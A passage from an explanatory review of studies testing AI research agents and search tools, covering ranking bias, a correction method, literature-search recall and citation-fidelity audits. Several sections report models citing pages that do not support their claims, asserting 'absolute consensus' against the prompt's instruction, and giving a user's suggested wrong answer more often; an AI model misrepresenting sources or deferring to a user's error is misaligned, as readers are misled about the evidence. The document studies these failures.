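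In one experiment, agents received a fixed set of documents for each question, called the candidate pool. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The average score of the whole pool can then serve as a baseline for the average score of the documents an agent opened.

One experiment tested Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debatable claims with evidence for and against each. Each pair of runs started with the same query, but the search tool ranked supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of pairs and the sequence of documents differed in 75%. After two documents, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. The researchers chose how strongly the ranking affected which documents the agent received,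 so an ordinary search engine might have a smaller or larger effect.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to correct for this selection. Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates the average score of the whole pool from the documents that one agent opened. It starts with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. When the agent opens a document, CESS compares the real score with the prediction and gives the difference more weight if the agent was unlikely to open that document. Pollsters similarly give extra weight to people from groups that seldom answer surveys.

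The basic formula is

estimate = M + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s).

M is the average prediction for the whole pool, N is the number of documents in it, and K is the maximum number of documents the agent can open. The sum covers the documents it opened. For each of these, Y is the real score, m is the predicted score, p is the probability that the agent would choose this document at that point, and s is the probability that it would search for that long. If only half the searches reach a fourth document, s is 0.5 and that document counts double.

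Each of the 40 studies of the reading programme scores 1 if it is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, and the true average is zero. Suppose the method predicts zero for every study, and an agent always opens four. Each time the agent picks a study, it has a 4.5% chance of picking any particular favourable one and a 0.5% chance of picking any particular unfavourable one, so 90% of the studies it opens are favourable and their average score is about 0.8.

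In the sum, each favourable study counts as 1 / (40 × 0.045) ≈ 0.56, and each unfavourable study counts as −1 / (40 × 0.005) = −5. These cancel out on average, since 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0. Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor, as long as the probabilities are right and the agent has some chance of opening each document.

A single estimate can still be far off. In 66% of searches, all four studies would be favourable and the estimate would be 0.56. In another 29%, one of the four would be unfavourable and the estimate would be −0.83. CESS therefore uses only part of the correction, which keeps the estimate closer to the original prediction. If it used half, these two estimates would become 0.28 and −0.42. The estimates then vary less from search to search but depend more on the quality of the predictions.

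If the agent has no chance of opening some documents, the method gives a range for the average score. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, a quarter of the pool is out of reach, and the rest has an average score of 0.4. The true average must then lie between 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.55. In one simulation, only 3.6% of the documents were within reach, and the range contained the true value every time. But the range would have been about 1.93 wide, out of a possible 2, so it would have given almost no information about the evidence.

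### How well the correction worked

CESS had its clearest success on 200 medical questions from a benchmark based on systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. It reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158, or 9%, compared with averaging the studies that the agents had opened. It also reduced by 39% the effect of ranking favourable or unfavourable studies first. Prediction alone had a much larger error of 0.257, so what the agents read was useful here.

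The improvement looks much larger for Open Deep Research, where CESS reduced the error by 60% and the effect of ranking by 87%. The table compares this experiment with another that used the same 36 debatable claims but allowed up to ten rounds of searching. "Wrong direction" means the estimate and the true average fell into different categories (positive, negative or roughly neutral).

| Method | Public agent: average error | Public agent: wrong direction | Up to ten rounds: average error | Up to ten rounds: wrong direction |
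|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents opened | 0.573 | 49% | 0.411 | 42% |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 33% | 0.420 | 67% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 31% | 0.310 | 52% |
| Same value for every question | – | – | 0.279 | 39% |

With the public agent, prediction alone achieved about 97% of the reduction in error, although it uses nothing the agent reads. In the longer searches, CESS was more accurate than averaging the opened documents but got the direction wrong more often. It also did worse than giving every question the same value, the average from a separate set of tuning questions. Combining that value with the average of the opened documents lowered the error further, to 0.243.

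A method can also become less sensitive to ranking just by making less use of what the agent read, so Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler method at the same level of accuracy. CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other 18. The experiments give good evidence that early documents can steer a search, but only mixed evidence that CESS can recover the balance of the pool from a short search.

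Even a perfect correction would not show how slanted a search had been. Suppose one agent reads mostly favourable studies and another mostly unfavourable ones. If the correction works, both estimates will be close to zero, so the difference between them will not show how differently the agents searched. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds generally. To measure the effect of an agent's decision, a researcher has to rerun the search with that decision changed.

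The experiment ran 4,800 searches on medical questions, using two language models. The documents to open were either chosen by the agent or picked at random, and the search either ended when the agent decided to stop or always ran for ten rounds. The effect of the agent's document choices on the evidence it read was fairly consistent across repeated searches on the same question, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. For the agent's decisions about when to stop, the correlation was only about 0.10. This suggests that an agent's choice of documents slants the evidence on a given question in much the same way each time, while the effect of stopping early is mostly unpredictable.

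Calculating CESS requires a complete list of the candidate documents and a record of the agent's probabilities at each step. Someone using a commercial tool normally has neither. CESS also measures which documents an agent opened, and an agent that reads a balanced set may still cite only one side in its report.

### Finding counter-evidence and using it

An agent can also find the contrary evidence, read it and still give the wrong answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each question had one correct answer, and some documents supported a wrong one. Because the people and events were invented, the models could not answer from their training data.

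The order of the search results also affected the models' answers. In one test, the first page contained one document supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Placing the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the result for the tenth uncertain. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of them. The models also saw different amounts of evidence in the two conditions, so the search process may not explain the whole difference.

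In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The table shows how results for four of the models changed, in percentage points, compared with searches where the user suggested no answer. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches that found counter-evidence | Searches in which the model opened it |
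|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

When the user suggested a name, Luna mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, perhaps because it put that name into its queries and the keyword search returned documents containing it. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it less often than it did without the suggestion. GLM-5 opened it about as often as it did without the suggestion but gave more wrong answers. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Opus 5 or two other Claude models.

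Xiao and Yu then told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although the rate at which it opened counter-evidence changed by only 1.5 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

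Counting how often an agent opens documents on each side would therefore have missed GLM-5's improvement and made MiniMax look better when it had become worse. These tests of instructions were exploratory, and the documents were only about 17 words long. Each question had a single correct answer. Research questions seldom do, so an agent that reads both sides of a literature must also judge how much weight each study deserves, which these experiments did not test.

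## Tests of AI research tools in use

When researchers supply the documents, they can see exactly what a model missed. A tool in everyday use searches the open web, where there is usually no list of everything relevant. A tester can still count what the tool missed by choosing a question for which someone has compiled such a list.

### A search for 102 known articles

A "Spanish plume" is a weather pattern that can bring severe thunderstorms to western Europe. For a review published in 2025, the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for that exact phrase. They found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues gave five AI tools the same task. Their prompt listed the sources searched for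 the review and asked for as many articles as possible, but the tools did not have the review itself.

An article belongs on this list if it is peer-reviewed and contains the phrase, so any listed article that a tool fails to report is an omission, with no dispute about relevance. This makes the list a better standard than an ordinary reference list, whose author may have cited selectively. It still depends on the original search, so omitting an article that Schultz and his colleagues missed would not count against a tool. The test is also weak evidence of how well the tools judge relevance, which is harder for most research questions than looking for a phrase.

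| Tool | Model | Articles found | Share of the 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude (web interface) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | – | 57 | 56% |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The other three tools are online assistants. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so the 19 it did not name may include some of the 45 articles counted as missed by every tool. The searches took place in July and August 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used.

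Schultz and his colleagues had classified 18 of the 102 articles as discussing the plume substantially and the other 84 as mentioning it only in passing. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18, so every tool missed at least 6.

Every article that the five tools named exists, so checking for invented references would have found no problems. Comparing the tools with each other would also have been misleading. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. The five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of at most 42 × 40 / 25 ≈ 67, but there were 102. Both tools use the same model and probably ran into many of the same barriers, so they missed many of the same articles.

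### Gaps by date and publisher

Together the tools found 21 of the 27 articles published since 2020 (78%), but only 34 of the 71 published between 1995 and 2019 (48%). They found 10 of the 11 articles in journals of the American Meteorological Society, which become free to read after a year, but only 13 of the 35 in *Weather*, a Wiley journal.

The gap in *Weather* exists partly because Wiley provides the magazine's articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so software can't search their text for a phrase. The tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of the 11 articles of the same age in other journals. Search engines also differ in what they index. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts.

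Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran each coding agent twice with the same prompt, once without a login and once signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. Most of the gain came from Wiley's journals, where each agent found 53 of the 62 articles after login.

Logging in opened paywalls and also let the agents into some websites that had blocked them as bots. Before login, the American Meteorological Society's site refused requests from Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles, but admitted Codex, which found eight. The test can't separate the effect of the subscriptions from the effect of getting past these blocks. But it does show that the same agent, given the same question, could find very different evidence depending on whether its user had signed in to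 a library.

### How gaps in access can slant a selection

A tool that cites every study it can reach may still cite one side more than the other if the studies on each side differ in age or publisher. Suppose that 15 of the 20 favourable studies of the reading programme date from 2020 or later and five from before 2000, while five of the unfavourable studies date from 2020 or later and 15 from before 2000. For these studies, the table uses the rates at which the two agents found recent and old articles on the Spanish plume.

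| Search | Found since 2020 | Found before 2000 | Favourable studies found | Unfavourable studies found | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no login | 33% | 6% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 67% |
| Claude Code, login | 93% | 39% | 15.9 | 10.5 | 60% |
| Codex, no login | 59% | 28% | 10.3 | 7.2 | 59% |
| Codex, login | 74% | 72% | 14.7 | 14.5 | 50% |

Without a login, two-thirds of the studies that Claude Code found would be favourable, although it did not select studies by their results. A login would reduce this slant for Claude Code and remove it for Codex, which found old and new articles about equally often once it had access. Finding more studies does not always make a selection more balanced. In this example, Claude Code with a login would find about 26 studies and Codex without one about 17, but about 60% would be favourable in both cases.

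The slant could just as easily go the other way. Among trials of pneumococcal vaccine in adults, the older ones had the favourable results, so a tool that found mostly recent trials would make the vaccine look worse. Al Kalbani and colleagues found gaps that could cause a slant, but they did not measure one because they did not sort the meteorology articles by conclusion. Comparing citation rates would detect such a slant in a finished report, but the checker would need access to the missing studies. A checker who uses the same tool with the same login may miss them too.

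### Syntheses written from all 102 articles

In another part of the test, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) each received all 102 articles and wrote a synthesis of them. The results therefore don't show how good a review would be if the tools had to find the articles themselves.

Two experts, Schultz (the lead author of the original review) and a storm researcher who had not worked on it, scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3. For insight, Schultz scored all three between 3.2 and 4.2, while the second expert scored them between 2.3 and 2.5. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight, and acknowledge that their prompt, which consisted mostly of warnings against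 errors, may partly explain this. The experts gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so the scores do not reliably show which tool is best.

The tools still had to choose what to cite. Claude Code cited 79 of the articles, including all 18 that discuss the plume substantially. NotebookLM cited 41, including 16 of the 18, and Codex cited 27, including 13 of the 18. Although Codex had found recent articles more easily than old ones in its searches, four of the five it left out dated from 2020 or later, and the other from 2005. Better access would not have prevented these omissions, because Codex already had the articles.

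All three tools overstated how far researchers agree. One synthesis reported "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited describing anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. When the tools classified the articles individually, they correctly labelled all 18 substantial discussions but also labelled between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A reader who relied on those labels would greatly overestimate how much research supports the findings.

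One synthesis contained an error that a fidelity check would have missed. It called the plume a warm, moist layer, as several later articles do, but the 1968 article that first described the plume defines it as a layer of warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the statement against one of the later articles would appear to confirm it, and only someone who knew the original definition would notice the error.

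### Working links and unsupported claims

Most tests of research tools check fidelity instead, because this does not require a list of the relevant literature. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. Software extracted each claim and its link and tried to open the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

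| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages about the right subject will overrate the report. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and nearly all the pages were relevant, but fewer than half supported the claims they were cited for.

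These support rates are probably somewhat low. The judge failed a claim when it was unsure whether the page supported it, as well as when the page contradicted the claim or did not mention it. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, so a page could fail for not supporting a sentence that the citation was not meant to cover. These rules applied to every model, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

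Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of times an agent could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 10 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported fell from 79% to 46% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with 2 uses to 58% with 150. More than 90% of the pages were relevant at every limit. Longer searches made these models' reports less faithful to their sources. Searching for longer can find missing studies, but the experiment did not measure whether it led to a more representative selection.

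### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Some of these may not be errors, because the researchers could not read posts and videos on social media, and weather pages had often changed by the time the software read them. If the social media sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

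The second audit found a much higher rate. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Their software classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. The software was stricter than human raters, and after correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

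Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their health category, though it included only 74 overviews, so the subject alone doesn't explain the gap between the two audits. The questions also differed. Agnoli and colleagues took theirs from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI systems. Many were long and complex, whereas trending searches are usually short. Xu and colleagues also accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that statement, which is a stricter test and the one a reader applies by clicking the link beside a claim.

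Agnoli and colleagues could also measure what the overviews left out, because physicians had listed the points that a good answer to each HealthBench question should include. These lists serve much the same purpose as an independent list of studies. On average, overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness. Length may explain part of the shortfall, since the physicians wrote the criteria for slightly longer answers.

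The proportion of an overview's statements that were supported was unrelated to how accurate or complete the overview was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. A fidelity check would therefore have been almost useless for identifying which overviews omitted important medical advice. The physicians did not specify which studies an answer should cite, so this result applies only to missing content.

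### One-sided answers to debate questions

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure balance directly in *DeepTRACE*. They gave AI search tools 168 questions on contentious subjects and 135 questions from experts in various fields. The table shows the results for five deep research tools as of 27 August 2025. A statement relevant to the question is "unsupported" if none of the sources listed in the answer support it.

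| Tool | Accurate citations | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but its text gives Gemini 40.3% and its table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile, since 58% of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements were supported by any listed source. The language model's judgements of support correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

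To measure one-sidedness, a language model sorted the statements in each answer by whether they agreed with the slant of the question, disagreed with it or were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side, so an answer with only neutral statements would also count as one-sided. The measure ignores how much evidence each side has. If all 40 studies of the reading programme were favourable, a fair summary might report nothing unfavourable and so count as one-sided. If the studies were evenly split, an answer with 12 favourable statements and one brief objection would count as balanced, although it would badly misrepresent the literature.

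The questions came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, so most of them probably have serious arguments on each side. One-sided evidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of these results. But the questions were also leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a tool that lists only reasons why it cannot may be doing what the user asked.

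Asking a question both ways gives stronger evidence. GPT-5 Deep Research mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly argued against one when asked why it should not be. The available evidence was presumably the same both times, so the wording of the question must have influenced the answer. A checker can run this test without compiling a list of studies, but the test does not show what a representative answer would contain.

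### The kinds of sources that models cite

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined what kinds of sources AI models cite. In March and April 2026 they gave ten models that could search the web 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Of the citations in the answers, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company websites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. The true share for social media is probably higher, because the researchers' software often could not open pages on those sites.

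These figures do not show that the models chose unfairly, because the questions covered subjects such as cooking, programming and personal finance, and for some of them a blog may be the best source. Seo and colleagues therefore had experts rate how suitable each type of source was for each subject. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable sources. Separately, 30.6% were attached to claims that seriously misrepresented the source or did not appear in it.

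Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other, so checking only one can change which model looks better. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and failed on fidelity 42.3% of the time, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%.

Seo and colleagues found that answers with many citations failed on fidelity less often than answers with few. This seems to conflict with what Onweller and colleagues found about longer searches, but they changed the search limit while keeping the model the same, whereas Seo and colleagues compared answers from ten models, some of which cite more sources than others.

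Models from the same company cited similar types of sources. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems. A second model from the same company may therefore add little as an independent check.

A report that cites six official documents on one side of a dispute and none on the other would score perfectly for suitability, even though its sources are not representative. But the type of source can affect balance when a publisher has an interest in the answer. All ten models gave the same answer to one question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. If the evidence had been less favourable to the products, a model relying on marketing blogs might have missed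 it.

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of Google's ordinary results. The cited websites had higher credibility ratings than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower ratings than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews on health with the top five results and found that the overviews cited more commercial health sites and scored slightly lower on four of six quality measures. Because ordinary search results are also an incomplete list of the evidence, these comparisons show only that the overviews select sources differently.

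### References from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to cite academic work in four fields without searching, and checked 69,557 references against three databases. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the references did not match a real paper closely enough to count as confirmed.

Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of the confirmed papers were free to read, compared with about 50–55% of published research. The median confirmed paper had about 360 to 1,130 citations, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. GPT-5-mini had the fewest unconfirmed references but also the highest share of free papers, at 91.8%, so it differed most from the published literature on this measure.

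The prompts requested either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which partly explains the high citation counts and makes them weak evidence of a bias towards famous papers. The prompts did not ask for free papers, but famous papers may be more likely than others to be free. Naser compared the references with published research in general and did not sort papers by their results. If studies with favourable results are cited more often, as Duyx and colleagues found, a preference for highly cited papers would tend to favour those studies.

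Naser also suggests filtering out invented references by keeping titles that several models name. Titles named by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles named by at least three. This filter is useful for checking that papers exist, but it could make a selection less representative. Models tend to agree on which papers to cite, so the filter will remove many real but little-known papers along with the invented ones. A checker looking for omitted studies should look up the titles that only one model suggests before discarding them.

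### Different lists from the same search

A tool may also return different sources each time someone uses it. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four AI tools with a baseline that a librarian compiled from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Each of the 16 runs could return up to 20 records. Kudelka checked whether each record was real and accurate, and how much the lists changed between runs.

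When the request was in ordinary language, the tools often returned fewer records than requested, made errors in the records and produced lists that overlapped little with the librarian's. Turning the request into a formal search, with terms joined by AND and OR, produced more records that Kudelka could verify. But the lists still changed between runs, even when the individual records were correct.

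If a tool's list changes from run to run, it can be one-sided by chance. Suppose a tool returns a random 20 of the 40 studies of the reading programme each time. Two runs would have only ten studies in common on average, and about one run in nine would include at least 13 studies from the same side, even if every record were correct. Variation between runs also limits what the search for the 102 articles can show about individual tools, because Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each one only once under each set of conditions.

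Combining several runs would even out random variation of this kind, but it would not recover articles behind a paywall or on a site that blocks the tool, because those would be missing from every run.
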